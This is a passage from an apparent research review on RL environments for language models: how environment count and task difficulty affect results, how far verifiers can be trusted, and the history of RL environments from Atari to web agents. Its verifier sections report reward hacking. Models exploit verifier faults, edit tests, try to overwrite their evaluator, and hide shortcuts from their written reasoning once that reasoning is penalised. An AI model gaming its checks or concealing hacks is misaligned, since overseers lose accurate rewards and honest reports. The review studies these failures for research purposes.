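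Both models scored highest with the most varied training material, but the margins are too small to be reliable. When Xu and colleagues changed how long their system waits before retiring an unproductive environment, the smaller model's score fell from 40.2% to 38.1%. That 2.1-point drop is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst training material in the table. The choice of material mattered far less than whether the model had any RL training.

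Experiments with agents that use tools show larger gains, partly because they start from a lower base. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score across four test areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments grew from zero to 1,978. Web search improved most, from 7% to 47%. Gains shrank beyond 500 environments. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because some of the total gain comes from training on tool use at all, and new environments also bring new tasks.

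*EnvFactory* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 environments, first by imitation and then by RL. More environments helped, but results improved more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if every environment were equally useful. The full collection had 2,575 tasks and produced better results than larger rival collections, which suggests that quality can partly make up for a smaller number of tasks.

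Some kinds of variety don't seem to matter. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents that learned to search for information in a single fictional world did equally well in a newly generated world of the same size that shared no facts with the first. They had learned how to search, and could apply this to new content as long as the rules stayed the same. A lab probably doesn't need a hundred copies of a search tool with different documents, though it may still need other tools.

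*Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports a data scaling law for software repair, in which the model kept improving as its training data grew. That model learned by imitating successful repairs, so the law may not hold for RL, where the model has to find the repairs itself.

### Tasks that suit the model

Adding environments helps less if their problems are too easy or too hard. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments together, they let each one adjust its own difficulty. After 400 steps, the environments had reached levels ranging from 0 to 12. Training the same models on problems drawn evenly from levels 0 to 20 gave consistently worse results. A level means something different in each environment, so a builder can't easily choose one range in advance that suits them all.

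Xu and colleagues got lower scores when they removed difficulty control from their system, and also when they stopped replacing environments in which the model was no longer making progress. They also noticed a trade-off between variety and difficulty. With a fixed budget, a model that trains on fewer environments gets more practice in each and can reach harder problems there.

*EnvHarness* compares equal numbers of environments, up to 300, from different sources. An agent that learned from ordinary benchmark environments solved 52.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and one that learned from automatically generated environments solved 50.4%. An agent that learned from environments adapted to its current ability scored higher than both. However, the agents learned by storing written lessons for later use, not by RL, and their weights never changed.

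*Learning from Less* (2026) reports that over 300 training steps, models trained on small sets of mixed difficulty did better than models trained on larger sets of uniform difficulty, and needed about one-fifth as many examples to reach the same result. The models were still improving when training stopped, so with more computing power, those trained on the larger sets might have caught up. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes returning more often to problems that the model solves about half the time. This saved computing power by speeding up learning at first, but heavy reuse made progress level off sooner, and the final model was about as good as ordinary training would have produced.

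### Existing abilities and new skills

One proposal reconciles most of these results. Pretraining gives a model many abilities that it uses unreliably, and a few examples are enough to make it use them reliably. Further examples of the same kind add little. But a model has to learn skills that pretraining did not teach, such as operating an unfamiliar program, from tasks that require them, so the supply and variety of tasks should matter a great deal for new skills.

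The first half of this proposal has good support. Putting a worked example in the prompt produced most of the improvement that RL on that example did, and a model improved at math without being given any problems to solve. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about existing abilities, but add that their result doesn't mean larger training sets are useless.

Researchers have tested the second half only indirectly. Zeng and colleagues ran the most relevant test on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that Nvidia had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in math, code, logic, science and instruction following. By the end of that training, the model had almost stopped improving.

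| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain on six benchmarks | Gain per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points | 0.14 points |
| 400 new environments | 1,100 | 3.37 points | 3.1 points |

At this stage, the supply of training material clearly limited this model more than computing power did. This result is the best experimental evidence for the view that environments are scarce. But the new material differed from the old in quantity, variety and difficulty all at once, and a different team had done the continued training on the original problems. The environments may also have brought out existing abilities that the original problems had not. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the starting model couldn't solve the test problems even with hundreds of attempts.

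A second comparison also fits the proposal. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no earlier RL training on reasoning and trained one copy on their environments and another on DeepMath, using the same setup. The copy trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average, with an advantage in code and logic. The two copies did about equally well on the AIME exams, which are more similar to DeepMath's problems than to the environments.

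None of these experiments measures how many tasks a model needs to learn a skill known to be missing from pretraining. Until someone measures that, the second half of the proposal is a reasonable inference, but other explanations also fit the results.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Nearly all the experiments that vary the supply of tasks use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. It is hard to predict how the results would change with size. A larger model learns more in pretraining, so it might need even fewer tasks to bring out its abilities. But the leading labs have presumably brought out most of those abilities already, and the skills their models still lack may mostly require new tasks. A lab that already owns thousands of environments also can't learn much about the value of the next thousand from an experiment that increases the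 number from 1 to 256.

A better experiment would start with a large model whose pretraining data the researchers know, and change one thing at a time:

| Run | Environments | Distinct tasks | Visits to each task | Pass rate at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | Mixed |
| More tasks | 100 | 100,000 | 1 | Mixed |
| More variety | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Mixed |
| Better match | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
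| More computing power | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Mixed |

The first four runs would use the same number of rollouts, of similar length. The researchers would test every model on new tasks in familiar environments, on unfamiliar environments, and on whole trades left out of training. They would also include a skill that the pretraining data can't contain, such as writing in a newly invented programming language, and separately vary the number of training tasks for it. They would need to repeat each run several times, because changes to minor settings can move scores by two points.

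If environments are the scarce input, the run with more variety should beat the baseline by a wide margin on unfamiliar environments. If computing power is the limit, only the last run should do clearly better. If every run improves results on familiar work but none improves them on the omitted trades, weak generalization is the more serious problem. More than one of these could be true, and the size of the gains would show how much each limit matters.

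The experiment would be expensive for a university but not for a leading lab. Suppose each of the first four runs takes 100,000 GPU-hours, about as much as the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, and the last takes ten times as much. Doing all five runs three times would take 4.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $8 million, assuming $2 an hour. A lab that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on environments has good reason to run a similar experiment, and may have done so without publishing the results.

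## Whether verifiers can be trusted to score the work

More tasks can make a model worse if the verifier is wrong, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. For one of them, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". Mechanize's engineers spend most of their week repairing verifiers. Some people conclude that the verifier is the scarce part of an environment and that the setting is comparatively easy to build. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment.

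Verifiers are scarcer than environments for work that comes with no ready-made check, which includes most office work. Where checking is easy, the environment can be the harder part to supply. Many of the GitHub changes that Badertdinov and colleagues discarded already had tests, but the old software was hard to run. Similarly, a lab can easily check an Amazon order but can't have a model practice placing one a thousand times.

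### What each kind of verifier misses

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward. It can also fail to recognize a right answer in an unfamiliar form. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct math answers without changing their meaning, such as by adding a period at the end, and ran them through four widely used checkers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the checker. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they gave different results on half of the cases. Models presumably write such variants less often than Xin did, so error rates in training may be lower. One checker also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a difference of 0.01%. It accepted every answer that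 was off by one when the correct number was at least 10,000, and none below that.

Unit tests check only the behavior that their author thought to test. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an automated attacker that searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests on a sample of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It found such a patch for 28.5% of the tasks. Ordinary failed attempts probably pass much less often, because they aren't searching for gaps in the tests. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that tests also can't distinguish a well-designed program from a clumsy one with the same output.

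Formal proof checkers come closest to a verifier that a model can't fool. In the programming language Lean, a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. But this shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may establish something trivial. An audit of five collections of Lean problems found 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove.

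A verifier can also compare a program with the original it is meant to copy, as in the replication training that Mechanize's founders proposed. Such a verifier misses differences on inputs it doesn't test, treats the original's bugs as correct, and doesn't measure whether a programmer could read or maintain the copy.

For reports, advice and other work without a stored answer, developers can have a language model judge the work on each item in a rubric. The judge may credit an item wrongly, or the rubric may omit something important. Some judges are easy to fool. When researchers gave them answers that contained only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes.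 In one study, nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent judges.

People can judge work that nobody knows how to write a rubric for, but they are slow and may reward what pleases them. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery in part to RL on users' preferences.

The venture investor Brian Zhan argues in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that environments made by people are "gameable by construction" and that lasting rewards come from measurements of the real world, such as laboratory tests of new materials. Flattery can't change an instrument's reading, but a laboratory test takes far longer than a unit test, and scoring 64 rollouts would require 64 experiments.

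*Checking the Checkers* gives rates for both kinds of error for several verifiers:

| Verifier | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Specialized math reward model, deliberately altered answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak model judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
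| Weak model judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The rubric rates were calculated by treating a panel of stronger models as correct, so they would miss errors that the panel shares. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting good answers, while language models more often err by accepting bad ones, which is the more dangerous error on hard tasks.

### Why hard tasks need stricter verifiers

Suppose a model truly solves a task on a share $p$ of its attempts. The verifier accepts every success, but it also accepts a share $f$ of the failures. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is then

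$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the verifier wrongly accepts 2% of failures, then out of 10,000 attempts, 200 succeed and 9,800 fail. The verifier accepts all 200 successes and 196 of the failures, so about half of the 396 rewarded attempts are wrong. At a solve rate of 50%, the same verifier accepts 100 of 5,000 failures, and only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

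| Share of failures accepted | Wrong rewards at a 2% solve rate | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 49% | 15% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 83% | 47% | 9.1% |
| 33.6% (the model judge on MATH-500) | 94% | 75% | 25% |

To keep wrong attempts below a tenth of all rewarded ones, a verifier can accept up to 11% of failures when the model solves the task half the time, but only about 0.23% when the model solves it 2% of the time. To be 95% sure of meeting the 0.23% limit, a builder would have to check about 1,300 failed attempts and find that the verifier accepted none of them, which helps explain why quality control takes so much labor.

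Screening tasks by pass rate doesn't solve this, because the builder sees only the verifier's scores. If a task is impossible and its verifier accepts 2% of failures, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 rollouts will pass. The task would then meet the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. Someone has to read the rollouts that passed to find the fault.

The calculation also assumes that a verifier is equally accurate on easy and hard problems. In one study in the survey, a model that judged answers without a reference rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

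### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Training can survive a surprising number of wrong rewards if they are random. In the example with two rates of 2%, a wrong attempt earns a reward 2% of the time and a correct one always does, so training still favors correct attempts. If the verifier also rejects a share $m$ of correct attempts, the average difference in reward between a correct attempt and a wrong one is

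$$J = 1 - f - m$$

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analyze when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. Their theory predicts that a model learns at a rate proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. $J$ is 0.98 in the example, about 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500 and 0.50 for the model judge.

Experiments support this only in part. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards, though Qwen models may have seen some of these problems before. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Rad and colleagues also found that false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$.

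*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power can make up for verifier errors. It trains models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, using deliberately wrong rewards and increasing numbers of rollouts per problem. The loss in accuracy persisted even with much more compute, which suggests that the errors do more than slow learning. If this holds for larger models, labs can't compensate for a shortage of sound verifiers by buying more chips.

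*Noise-corrected GRPO* proposes a less demanding remedy that estimates how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, then adjusts the training updates accordingly. This raised math scores by up to 6.7 points, according to *Checking the Checkers*, but someone first has to label a sample of answers correctly. The survey also found no test of such corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

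Verifier errors are much more dangerous when they consistently reward wrong answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and planted faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors only delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the model learned to use another format. But when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word. It kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off at 64.3% instead of 85.6%.

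Changing the word to "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The model stopped doing the arithmetic and learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. This can happen even if the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because training makes the wrong answers it accepts more common. The overall error rate can be misleading, since a verifier that accepted errors on both sides of the right answer caused a plateau, while a stricter version with lopsided errors caused a collapse. Switching to a perfect verifier on every tenth training step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step.

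Models do not exploit every consistent error in a verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied test suites that accept the same wrong programs every time. These suites inflated the training score by about eight points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and false acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps. Presumably, the errors differed too much from task to task for the model to learn a general way to exploit them.

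Models are more likely to learn such tricks on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and a trick also works 2% of the time, both get about equal reinforcement. If the model instead solves the task half the time, honest solutions outnumber successful tricks 25 to one. In one experiment in the survey, models that could overwrite their own evaluator tried to do so and failed, returned to honest attempts, and later succeeded in overwriting it. This happened most readily when honest attempts rarely earned rewards.

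### Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention

Reward hacking is older than language models. In an early robotics experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. Other models have found the answer to a coding task in later versions of the repository.

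Developers have learned to prevent some reward hacking. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced it in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the model. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which fixing weaknesses in the grading of tool-using agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a drop in visible cheating can mean that a model has learned to hide it.

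In a Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

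Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning to find faults in a verifier, and penalizing that reasoning can remove the evidence without fixing the fault. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize written reasoning.

Another concern is that training will make models try to satisfy the verifier itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model that its grader favors one behavior and another authority, such as the law, favors a different one. They then track which one the model follows at different stages of RL. vigji (2026) ran this test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and could not reproduce their result, so it may depend on the model or on how developers train it.

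### Wei's law and the results of late 2026

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easiest to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passing or failing. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. People can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, which is part of the work of building an environment.

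Some successes in late 2026 fit the claim. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that in October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of approximate solutions to optimization problems, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. An AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, passed Lean's check in November, according to a 2026 post by the researcher Sophie Huiberts. By October, hobbyists were also using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which had taken volunteer teams years, according to a 2026 article by 404 Media. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) notes that this work suits AI agents because a program can check the result against the original.

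These successes have other possible causes. The models also had better pretraining and more computing power, and labs assign many people to math and programming for prestige and revenue. A Lean check of a finished proof doesn't show that Lean provided the rewards in training, because a model could learn from ordinary written proofs and translate its result afterwards. An agent rebuilding a game can run the comparison repeatedly as it works, which would help even without training on such tasks. People also hear more about successes that are easy to confirm, and it might take years to confirm that a model had devised an excellent business strategy.

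The proofs also suggest that Wei's fifth condition, that solutions can be ranked by quality, is not essential, since Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. A fairer test of the law would compare kinds of work that have similar commercial value and pretraining coverage but differ mainly in how easy they are to check.

### Models as judges of less checkable work

AI has also improved at work that no simple program can score, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Patel and AJ argued in 2025 that RL already worked outside checkable domains because one model can score another against a rubric. OpenAI used this method to train o1 to handle unsafe requests, and it trained its research agent, Deep Research, on a mix of checkable and model-judged tasks. Alibaba trained Qwen3 using rules and model judges, with reference answers for some tasks and without them for others. Patel and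 AJ expected better reasoning to produce better judges, which would train better models.

*Checking the Checkers* reports a study in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the trained model worse than when it started, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But even an accurate judge can't make up for a bad rubric. When researchers trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented this increase. The model then got better at satisfying the rubric, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

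Models trained with rubrics scored higher on OpenAI's health test when the rubric writers had seen reference answers (35.9, compared with 32.0). Using reference answers moves some of the expert's work from scoring answers to writing good examples, but doesn't remove it. Developers also have to look for faults during training. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. A separate auditing agent that had not been told the biases flagged all six runs.

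The model used for the final check can misjudge answers too. In another experiment, models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard of quality. These answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark that uses a model as judge.

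## Earlier shortages of training environments, 2012 to 2023

RL researchers complained about a lack of good environments long before anyone trained language models in them. Between 2012 and 2023, they were short of varied test games, levels within each game, practice time on real robots, and web tasks. They overcame some of these shortages within a few years. The project most similar to today's office environments failed, and agents could do its simpler tasks with little training only after language models arrived.

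### Atari games and a common interface

In 2012, researchers who wanted to show that a learning program was good at many things could usually test it on only a few adjustable problems. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) objected that people could tune a program to such a small set. They wanted varied, interesting problems designed by somebody else, and found them in the more than 500 games made for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console.

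The software gives a learning program the same interface to every game. The program receives the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and gets a reward, usually the change in the score. To add a game, a developer mainly has to specify how to read the score and recognize the end of the game. The software can run games at up to 100 times normal speed. One training run in the paper lasted 5,000 games of up to five minutes each, or as much as 17 days of play. The software could run that in about four hours if the learning program kept up.

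The learning programs beat simple strategies, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best strategy was to avoid losing points by refusing to play. DeepMind's deep Q-networks later made the collection famous. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that research teams were evaluating their agents on it in very different ways.

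OpenAI tried to make results easier to compare by giving Atari games, simulated robots, a small version of Go and other existing problems the same two commands, as described in *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016). One command resets the environment, and the other carries out an action and returns an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the attempt is over. Each environment has a version number that changes whenever its behavior does. Gym added few new problems, but it let researchers switch between existing ones without rewriting the agent. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes Gym's successor, still reports that a lack of standardization often hinders RL research.

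### OpenAI Universe

Gym's games were far narrower than the work people do on computers. OpenAI's *Universe* (December 2016) could turn almost any program into an environment. An agent saw the pixels of a remote desktop and operated its keyboard and mouse, so nobody needed access to the program's code. The first release had about a thousand environments, including browser tasks, small Flash web games, and the commercial game Grand Theft Auto V. OpenAI hoped a single agent would learn from all of them and then quickly master unfamiliar ones.

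Jack Clark, who worked on the project, wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that AI's new "strategic battleground" was environments and computation rather than static datasets (Clark, 2016), a conclusion that could appear in a 2025 essay about RL environments.

Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the release had a reward function. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the numbers off the screen. Even a correctly read score could reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat race in which the agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

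OpenAI replaced Universe 16 months after its launch. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) gives three reasons for Universe's poor results. The environments ran asynchronously, so a game continued while the agent was choosing its action. Each copy of an environment could run only in real time. Reading the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable.

The replacement, Gym Retro, went back to console games running in emulators, where software can read the score directly from memory. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announced more than 1,000 games that May, about as many environments as Universe had offered, without the engineering faults OpenAI had blamed. But existing algorithms still struggled with the many games that rarely awarded points or required planning more than a few seconds ahead. The engineering faults therefore can't fully explain why Universe disappointed.

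Agents also transferred little of what they learned to new environments. In OpenAI's tests on Sonic the Hedgehog, practice on other levels nearly doubled one algorithm's performance on the test levels. But people still scored far higher after two hours of practice and an hour on each test level, even though the algorithms had about 18 hours on each test level.

### Generated levels

An agent that plays the same Atari game thousands of times meets almost identical situations, so it may be memorizing moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels, to measure how much variety an agent needs. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, with the same total amount of practice, and tested them on unseen levels.

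In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. At an hour per level, a designer would need about five years of full-time work to make that many for a single game, while the generator can produce them with almost no extra work.

In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels but did poorly when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, which showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

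Procgen solved the shortage of levels, but it tested agents only on new levels of the game they had trained on. Its figure of 10,000 training levels also doesn't apply to pretrained language models, because Procgen agents started with no knowledge.

### A robot hand trained in simulation

Real robots are slow, expensive to run and prone to break, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues used only simulation to train the network that controlled OpenAI's robot hand (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). An ordinary program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

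No simulator matches a real hand exactly. The team's answer was to train on a huge number of slightly different simulations, in the hope that the network would treat reality as one more variation. Each adjustable property $i$, such as friction or gravity, has a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, and each simulation draws a value from that range. At first, the range contains only the value measured on the real robot. From time to time, the system sets one property to the edge of its range and measures the network's average performance $\bar p$ there. For the upper edge, the rule is

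$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_H \\ \phi_i^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_L \end{cases}$$

where $t_H$ and $t_L$ are thresholds for good and poor performance and $\Delta$ is the size of the step. The range widens as the network improves, so the training remains difficult without anyone having to adjust it by hand.

Over several months, the network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That is more than the 10,000 years that Mechanize's founders want for large-scale RL, but all of it went into one task. The skill transferred imperfectly to the real hand, which solved about 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

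Automatic variation of the simulation replaced real-world trials, but building the simulator still took skilled engineering work. Akkaya and colleagues added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers after finding that the real joints moved differently from the simulated ones. They also had to bevel the edges of the simulated cube's pieces because perfectly square ones made the cube too hard to turn.

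### Tasks that adapt to the learner

The robot project varied the physics around a task that people had chosen, but other researchers wanted a program to invent the tasks too. In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, which trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It starts with flat ground and repeatedly makes altered copies of existing courses, adding gaps, stumps or rougher terrain. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on the others, and sometimes a skill learned on one kind of terrain helps on another. POET produced walkers that could cross courses on which training from scratch failed.

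DeepMind applied a similar idea on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world described in 2021. A program generated the terrain and built the rules of each game from simple relations, such as holding a yellow ball or standing near a purple cube. DeepMind filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent, much as Zeng and colleagues later did for language models. The final agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. They could make progress on most unfamiliar games in the same world, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, without further training.

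In a 2019 paper on what he called AI-generating algorithms, Clune proposed three pillars for research: AI that designs its own network structures, AI that designs its own learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of environments to learn in. He argued that learned components had often replaced hand-designed ones in AI systems, and he expected the same to happen with training environments. POET and XLand partly support his argument. Both generated tasks that suited the learner better than a fixed list would have, but they assembled them from terrain, objects and goals that people had programmed, so an agent in XLand could not have learned an unrelated skill such as bookkeeping.

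### Web tasks after pretraining

Researchers also kept working on the web tasks from Universe. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues named two main challenges: collecting a large and varied set of tasks, and giving each a clear, repeatable reward even though websites change. They paid crowdworkers to write tasks and saved web traffic to create offline copies of sites, much as environment startups do today.

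An agent that almost never succeeded could learn little even from a good copy of a website. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, a 2019 paper, describes a flight-booking task with about 100 elements on the page and more than 14 million possible instructions. An agent that clicks at random among 100 elements has one chance in 10 billion of making five particular clicks in order. Most attempts therefore gave no learning signal, which is the most extreme form of the problem of uniform groups. OpenAI had encountered the same problem when it launched Universe. Agents couldn't learn some browser tasks through RL but could learn them by imitating people.

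In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had built a web agent for Universe, called the effort "way too early". He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that rewards were too sparse and that the agents lacked the representations that language models now acquire in pretraining. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* also concludes that prior knowledge was what had been missing.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that tried a new kind of agent on the old tasks. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) gave GPT-3.5 an expanded version of Universe's small browser tasks and had it write, criticize and revise a plan before acting. With no reward function and only a handful of demonstrations per task, it did about as well as the best earlier system, which had needed tens of thousands of demonstrations. The comparison somewhat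 favors the language model, because it read the page's underlying code and could click on named elements, whereas Universe agents had only pixels. But Kim and colleagues did no RL, so more computing power for RL can't explain the result.

OpenAI later returned to RL for computer use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team behind ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, codenamed its computer-use component "World of Bits 2". One team member said that a model must already be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins. Another guessed that training used roughly 100,000 times more compute than in 2017, so pretraining wasn't the only change. Some of Universe's practical problems also remained. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, the team describes real websites going down or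 hitting capacity limits during training.

### Office and research work compared with games

Researchers ended the shortages of games and levels within a few years, but more than six years passed between Universe and the experiment with GPT-3.5. The eventual solution was a better-prepared agent, which adding more websites could not have produced. These cases are few, and people remember successful projects better than abandoned ones, so they are a weak basis for predicting how long a shortage will last. They are more useful for identifying what made generation work.

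| Work | Can a program reproduce the rules? | Is scoring exact? | Are attempts quick and cheap to repeat? | Did agents start with useful knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, POET and XLand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but they could earn rewards early |
| Robot hand | Approximately | Yes | In simulation | No, but they could earn rewards early |
| Universe | It ran the original programs | For some tasks | No | No |
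| Office work today | For software, but not for people | For some tasks | In copies, but not on live sites | Yes, except about a particular employer |
| AI research today | Yes, for code | For measured results | Often not | Yes |

Office work now meets the condition that Universe's agents most clearly failed to meet. Copies of office software also avoid the engineering faults that OpenAI listed, because a copy can pause while the model computes its next action and a verifier can read the copy's database directly. A program could generate thousands of different expense claims for such a copy and record the correct total for each.

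Scoring is still a problem for tasks that have no single correct answer. *WebGym* (2026) builds web tasks procedurally but evaluates them with rubrics, which brings back the errors of model-based judges. Many real tasks come with only an evolving idea of what the agent should have done, according to a summary of a talk by Will Brown of Prime Intellect (AI Engineer, 2026). A program can generate 10,000 inboxes full of customer complaints, but somebody still has to define a good reply and simulate how customers react.

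AI research needs less simulation because the experiments run on real code. Scoring can also be exact when the goal is a measured result, such as a lower error on a fixed test, but no exact score exists for choosing a question worth studying. Repeated attempts are also expensive and slow. If each attempt includes an experiment that occupies one chip for a day, at $2 an hour, 64 rollouts cost about $3,100 before the model's own computing. That is more than six times the $480 that Mechanize estimates for a whole task, and nobody can speed up the experiment as they could an Atari game. Smaller experiments are cheaper, but their results may not hold for large models, which is another kind of sim-to-real gap.

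## Whether AI can build the environments

The claim that environments are the scarce input depends most on whether AI models can build good ones by themselves. If they can, a developer can use computing power to produce training material, and the shortage of environment-building labor should end. AI is better at some parts of this work than others. At Mechanize, coding agents already write most of the code for a task, but a typical task still takes an engineer about a week.

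### From choosing a skill to closing shortcuts

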